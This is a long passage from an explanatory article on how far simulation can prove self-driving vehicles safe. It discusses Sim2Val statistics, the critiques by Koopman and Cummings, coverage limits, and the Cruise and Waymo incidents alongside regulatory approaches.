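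The number is harder to interpret because Urtasun does not say how many drives there were or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance traveled, 0.3% for a truck going 100 km/h for 20 seconds (556 meters) is 1.7 meters, which could matter a great deal beside a vehicle stopped on the shoulder. Her five examples are all ordinary highway driving, such as changing lanes for merging traffic or taking an exit, and they score between 99.0% and 99.8%. In the small-car experiments, too, pure simulation predicted every success on the easy course and gave wrong results only on harder ones.

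Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports the company's claim that its simulation is now accurate enough to prove its driverless trucks are safe without running them for miles on real roads. To support that claim, Waabi would have to show that simulated and real paths still match in drives where the truck nearly crashes. A high average score across mostly routine maneuvers can't show this, because a few bad mismatches in near-crashes would hardly lower the average.

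### How an imperfect simulator can save road miles

A simulator whose results differ substantially from those on the road can still be useful if engineers use it to correct road results rather than replace them. *Sim2Val* (2025), by Luo, Yang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, does this with a statistical method called control variates.

Suppose a company wants to know how close its cars come to other vehicles at intersections, on average. It drives through n intersections and records the closest distance each time; call these results F. It rebuilds the same n drives in simulation and gets results G. Then it simulates k other intersections, perhaps from old recordings, and gets results G′. Its estimate of the true average is

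estimate = mean(F) + β × [mean(G′) − mean(G)]

The bracketed term corrects for luck in which real drives were sampled. If the simulated distances are larger in the n paired drives than in the k extra ones, the real drives probably happened to be easier than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate. A constant error in the simulator, such as making every gap half a meter too wide, appears in both simulated means and cancels out.

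The number β sets the size of the correction. With the best choice, β = [k / (k + n)] × Cov(F, G) / Var(G), the variance of the estimate, which measures its uncertainty, is

variance = [Var(F) / n] × [1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²]

Here ρ is the correlation between the paired road and simulated results, and Var(F)/n is the variance of the company's estimate without a simulator. When simulated drives far outnumber real ones, k/(k + n) is close to 1, and about 1 − ρ² of that variance remains. At ρ = 0.9, 19% remains, so the company needs about a fifth as many real drives for the same precision. At ρ = 0.5, 75% remains, so it needs three quarters as many.

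Luo and colleagues tested this method with real driving logs and Nvidia's internal neural reconstruction simulator. For intersections, they used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 extra simulated ones. The real and simulated values for the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the method cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives to match that precision. The estimate fell from 10.6 to 9.6 (presumably meters), so other vehicles had probably been slightly farther away than usual in the 138 real drives. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs, the variance fell by 69.5%.

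More simulated drives would have helped. With 138 pairs and 781 extra drives, even a perfect correlation would have left 15% of the variance.

A correlation of 0.995 is impressive but not very surprising, because the simulator rebuilt drives that the same software had already completed, and the closest distance to another vehicle depends largely on where the other vehicles were. In a different experiment, with a four-legged robot, simulation predicted real results poorly. The correlation between real and simulated errors in the robot's speed was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by just 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the robot's speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used up some of the paired runs, and the variance still fell by only about 6%.

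Another experiment used open-loop simulations to predict the results of closed-loop ones, which take more computing time. This cut the variance by up to 22%, or 35% with a trained model. The method could save developers computing time, but the experiment involved no new road tests.

The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues say that rare, severe outcomes need separate treatment. If none of the 138 drives ends in a crash, every real crash result is zero and the correlation can't be calculated. Even if a simulator had a correlation of 0.9 with real deaths, measuring the human death rate to within 20% would still take about 1.7 billion miles, down from RAND's 8.8 billion. Nobody could confirm that correlation without real deaths to compare with the simulated ones.

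### Rare events leave little to compare

Engineers can check a simulator only against real results, but they need it most for events that rarely happen on the road. Suppose they want to show, with 95% confidence, that their simulator wrongly passes the car in fewer than 1% of cases where a child runs out in heavy snow. By the same arithmetic as for deaths, they would need about 300 real cases without a single wrong pass. If such a case arises once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 3 billion miles to collect them, so the simulator would not save any driving.

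Developers can stage some of these events. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe how Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle. A few laboratories have chambers that make artificial rain, fog or spray, though only three of the 235 mapped studies used one. Developers can stage only the dangers they have thought of and have the means to repeat.

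Crash reports document real events that nobody would stage. Thirteen of the mapped studies are about how realistic simulated crashes are, and one of them, by Oladimeji and colleagues, compares reconstructions with the original accidents. A reconstruction that reproduces the skid and the impact is evidence for the simulator's physics, but much weaker evidence about what the self-driving software would have done, because the software wasn't driving in the original crash. Waymo's study of fatal crashes in Chandler has this limitation.

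Mixed reality testing exposes a real vehicle to simulated hazards. In Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*, a truck drives on a test track while a computer inserts simulated road users into its sensor data. The truck's tires, brakes and onboard computer are real, so its stopping distance on a snowy track would also be real. But a child in the test would still be simulated, and the truck might detect a virtual child more easily than a real one. Virtual objects can also appear in the wrong place. In a 2025 experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the overlap between the real and virtual outlines of a pair of obstacles fell from 75% at 40 centimeters to 29% at 160 centimeters.

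Developers can also check the parts of a rare event separately. Snow, children and icy roads are each common, so a company can compare the simulator with reality on each one and hope that the combination works too. Nvidia's lidar test shows the risk of this approach. For the brighter panel, the simulated share of returned points was within about 7% of the real share at 101 meters without plexiglass, and within about 4% at 24 meters with it. At 101 meters with plexiglass, the simulated lidar got back 78% of the points, while the real one got back 46%.

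## What do critics say simulation cannot prove, and what is the reply?

Even if a simulator matched the road perfectly, somebody would still have to decide what to simulate. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has made this objection since at least 2019. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argued in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that simulation saves developers from waiting for a known rare event to happen on the road, but that developers can't use it to learn which rare events matter. Learning that takes just as many miles of driving as before, although ordinary human-driven cars can do much of it.

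Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, used to advise NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. She wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that developers should test in simulation "but predominantly in the real world", because nobody can model every possibility. One of her examples is a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said its software had used the size of a normal bus to estimate where this one ended, and had rejected lidar data showing the true position. The car would have passed a test in a simulator that contained only normal buses.

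Koopman and Cummings are criticizing the general use of simulation as safety evidence. Neither of them names Lebaredian.

### Too many edge cases to list

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. Many edge cases are unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. A car at a stop sign should behave differently depending on whether a pedestrian is leaning on the pole or a construction worker is holding it. Koopman also describes seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something looked odd, then realized the dog was straining against a leash he couldn't see. An engineer could include people, dogs and roads in a simulator without thinking to add the leash.

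Koopman thinks there are too many edge cases for developers to catch them all, so they need to catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. He says that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Waymo's road record suggests that he is too pessimistic about average injury rates, though not necessarily about the rarest situations.

### Lebaredian's answer on unknown unknowns

An unknown unknown is a hazard that nobody has thought of, so no test plan includes it. Rubloff raised this problem with Lebaredian at GTC, asking how anyone can tell when simulations have covered enough of the long tail. Lebaredian replied, "simulation relative to what?" He said the only alternative is to gather information from the real world, and developers would still have to decide when they had enough. A company doesn't know which rare situations its fleet has missed until one of them causes a failure,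 possibly a tragic one. Once such an event is known, he said, "simulation becomes the best tool we have", because developers can keep testing their systems on that event.

Lebaredian is right that a road fleet has the same blind spot. But he concedes most of Koopman's point, because in his account developers discover the hazard on the road and only then simulate it. This can protect people who meet the hazard later, but not the first person who does. Developers can also learn about hazards from sources other than their own fleets, such as crash reports, traffic law and the experience of bus drivers and firefighters.

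Nvidia made a stronger claim in 2019, when Greenstein wrote in *The Test Fleet of the Future Is Virtual* that accurate traffic models could let simulated tests play out unscripted. The test car and other road users would react to each other, he wrote, making it possible to find "the unknown unknowns".

This is partly true. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews programs that search a simulator for failures. The programs treat the driving software as a black box and vary its surroundings until it fails. Some look for the most likely failure, and others estimate the probability of failing. Such a search could find that the car fails when a cyclist swerves just as a van door opens in low sun, even if no engineer had thought of that combination. But it can't find the leash problem if the simulator doesn't include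 leashes.

World models might ease this limit, since a network trained on enough video could add a leash that no one specified. Waymo (2026) says closed-loop simulation lets it "discover and test" some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them, which is a stronger claim than Lebaredian's. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo's world model can produce tornadoes and wandering elephants. These are impressive examples of rare events, but not of unknown ones, because Waymo already knows about them. Koopman expects generated data to help with some combinations but not to be enough.

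### Chip testing and coverage

Lebaredian said there is "actual science and math" for testing systems this complicated. He compared a self-driving car to a computer chip, which has too many combinations of inputs and outputs to test them all, so engineers have to choose the right tests. Nvidia works with Foretellix, a company with roots in chip verification. According to Lebaredian, Foretellix developed a formal language for describing test scenarios and measuring coverage, and when its platform finds poorly covered scenarios, Nvidia's simulator can fill in the gaps.

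The analogy is good on one point, which is that chip engineers have methods for choosing a useful set of tests from an impossibly large number, and developers of self-driving cars need such methods too. But a chip has a specification that gives the correct output for each input, and its inputs arrive through a fixed set of connections, while nobody has written a complete specification of a street. Lebaredian also spoke of testing a chip as it "comes off the line", which normally means checking one copy for manufacturing defects. Validating driving software is closer to checking the chip's design.

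Coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios that a developer has tested. Foretellix's *Why High-Fidelity Sensor Simulation Is Critical for AV Development and Testing* describes combining records of real drives with simulation results to find the gaps, then generating scenarios to fill them. The percentage depends on what the developer counts. For the snowy road described earlier, which has eight details with five values each, a developer who counts every combination needs 390,625 tests for full coverage. Another developer, who only requires every pair of values to appear together at least once, such as heavy snow with a fast child, has 700 pairs to cover, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. Both could report 100%, but the second might miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values appear together.

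Neither percentage includes anything outside the eight details. The effect on safety can be written as a sum. Let pᵢ be the share of real miles that fall into situation i on the developer's list, and cᵢ the car's crash rate per mile in that situation. Let p₀ and c₀ be the same quantities for everything not on the list. Then

overall crash rate = Σ pᵢcᵢ + p₀c₀

Simulation can help estimate each cᵢ if it is accurate enough. The shares pᵢ have to come from real traffic, and testing the listed situations cannot help estimate the last term. Suppose the list covers 99% of miles, and the car crashes once per 100 million miles there. If it crashes once per 100,000 miles in the other 1%, its overall rate is about 11 crashes per 100 million miles, eleven times the rate found in testing. A developer with 100% coverage of the list could not tell this car from one that handles the unlisted situations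 perfectly.

### Billions of simulated miles

The number of simulated miles is even less informative than coverage. Greenstein said 3,000 DRIVE Constellation units could drive more than a billion miles a year, and Waymo refers to tens of billions of miles in simulation. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that even billions of miles need a test plan that includes everything the car would have met over the same distance on the road.

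Greenstein answered that every simulated mile contains something of interest. Koopman and his coauthors accept that this is an advantage, since a mile with a child running into the road is worth more than a mile of empty freeway. But this means a mileage total can understate or overstate how much a company has tested, so it is a poor measure.

Repeating the same tests has another weakness, which software engineers call the pesticide paradox. If engineers fix bugs until the software passes a set of tests, they know only that it is free of the bugs those tests can find, and it may still fail in a slightly different situation. Developers can partly guard against this by withholding some scenarios from the engineers who fix the software and by adding new ones from real driving.

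### Simulated people and AI-made worlds

Weisong Shi, then a computer scientist at Wayne State University, told VentureBeat that simulators should include more kinds of pedestrians, such as people with strollers, in wheelchairs or not paying attention. Ideally, he said, they would behave like real pedestrians. Nvidia responded in 2019 by supporting traffic models that its partner Cognata had built from traffic-camera recordings. These models make ordinary behavior more realistic, but cameras rarely record the unusual behavior that matters most. A model that reproduces how pedestrians usually cross a street may almost never include a pedestrian who stops in front of a moving car.

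Cummings objects more harshly to AI-generated worlds. She told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models is "the ultimate in hubris" and will lead to deaths. Koopman asked, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

In reply, Waymo cited its safety record and Waabi cited its 99.7% realism score. Waymo's record is good evidence about its cars, but it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed or whether the simulator's results are accurate. Waabi's reply is more relevant because pairing simulated drives with real ones supplies the ground truth Koopman asked for, though only for the kinds of driving in the pairs. Waymo also recognizes the danger of circular testing. It uses a separate AI critic to look for bad driving in simulation and on the road, and says that without a good critic its driving software risks "grading its own homework". But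 Waymo built the critic as well, so outsiders still need another way to check the software's driving.

### Cruise and the woman under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software didn't detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

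*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash. The full sequence was unusual, but it may have been partly foreseeable because it began with ordinary events. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds. It gained 8 mph while she was crossing its lane because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. When she entered the robotaxi's lane again, immediate braking would still have avoided hitting her.

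A simulator could easily have staged a pedestrian stopping halfway across a street with cars approaching, but the result would have depended on the scoring. If the test counted only collisions, the robotaxi would have passed the first time, when it sped up toward her, because she got out of its way. Koopman points out that California's traffic rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

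The robotaxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and the dragging that followed would have been much harder to show in simulation. Many driving tests treat a collision as a failure, and if the test ends there, the engineer never sees what the car does next. A simulation of the dragging would also need to model a person under the car, mostly hidden from lidar, and a wheel slipping against her body. A simpler method might have worked better. Engineers could have fed the collision detector a frontal impact with the lidar view blocked, or a safety reviewer could have asked whether a car that has just hit a person should ever move again without human approval.

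### Waymo and the school buses

A stopped school bus is a familiar hazard, not an unknown unknown. US drivers learn that they must stop for one when its red lights are flashing. Yet in the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them too early. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the problem to a software release dated August 20. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move on.

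Simulation is well suited to catching this kind of mistake because a developer can run every new release through the same school-bus scenarios and compare the results with those of the previous release. The scenarios would have to continue after the car stopped, because that is when the fault appeared. Waymo doesn't say in the recall report which tests it ran on the August release, so it is unclear whether it didn't run the right scenario or its simulation failed to reproduce the fault.

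Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, after what it called "successful validation". A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how the public can trust future announcements that a problem is fixed.

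At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped correctly for a school bus on January 12, 2026. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A simulation that tested only the driving software, or assumed that remote assistants always answer correctly, would not have shown this failure.

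### Waymo and the power outage

In December 2025 a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and got through more than 7,000 of them on the Saturday of the outage. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that they backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

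The hazard was foreseeable. Waymo had handled smaller outages with the same procedure and hadn't adapted it to a larger fleet. Simulation could also have shown the problem, even without accurate light or radar. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a dark signal every two minutes, and one time in ten the car asks for help. That makes 50 requests a minute. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 a minute, and after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting. An engineer could find this backlog with a spreadsheet. A perfect simulation of one car at one dark signal wouldn't show it, because the assistant would answer right away.

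Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, which is also a problem with the fleet rather than any one car. Koopman told Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, that human drivers react in different ways, while a fleet running the same software can fail in the same way everywhere at once. He proposed a full rehearsal in San Francisco, modeled on the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years, because a live drill can expose unrecognized assumptions. A drill might well have revealed the backlog, but turning off a third of the city's traffic lights to hold one would be impractical.

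### Simulation in a safety case

Guidance from the University of York says developers must validate a simulation before it can contribute significantly to a safety case or justify less testing on real roads. It describes simulated tests as useful for showing that a system copes with known triggers of failure, but less suited to arguments about the remaining risk.

European rules take a similar approach. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 for approving fully automated vehicles allows virtual tests but requires a credibility assessment of the simulation. The manufacturer must show, among other things, how accurately the simulation reproduces real data and whether it suits the purpose. UN guidelines for validating automated driving combine virtual tests with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring of vehicles in service.

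In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which include no driving test for the software. NHTSA can step in when it suspects a defect, as it did with the school buses. States can set conditions. California let Cruise operate without a driver, then suspended its permits three weeks after the dragging. Koopman wants federal standards to test how automated vehicles behave around school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railroad crossings. He says such a test would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road but would not prove that the others are safe. Axios reported in February 2026 that regulators might eventually use simulated driving tests to decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. Urtasun told Axios that companies should first have to prove their simulators are realistic.

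Nvidia also treats simulation as only one source of evidence in its safety program, Halos. According to Potter, Halos Safe links simulation, tests of the car's software and computer, road trials and monitoring of the working fleet, using shared scenarios and performance targets. Regulators can trace each piece of evidence to a specific test. Nvidia developed the evaluation process with partners including TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company.

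This is a more cautious position than Lebaredian's strongest statements about simulation, and it fits his answer at GTC. Traceable records would help an investigator find out whether a company had tested a new release in school-bus scenarios. They can't show that the list of scenarios is complete, so Halos Safe still relies on fleet monitoring to find missing scenarios. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known school-bus incident, on September 22, 2025, but the faulty release was already on the road by then.
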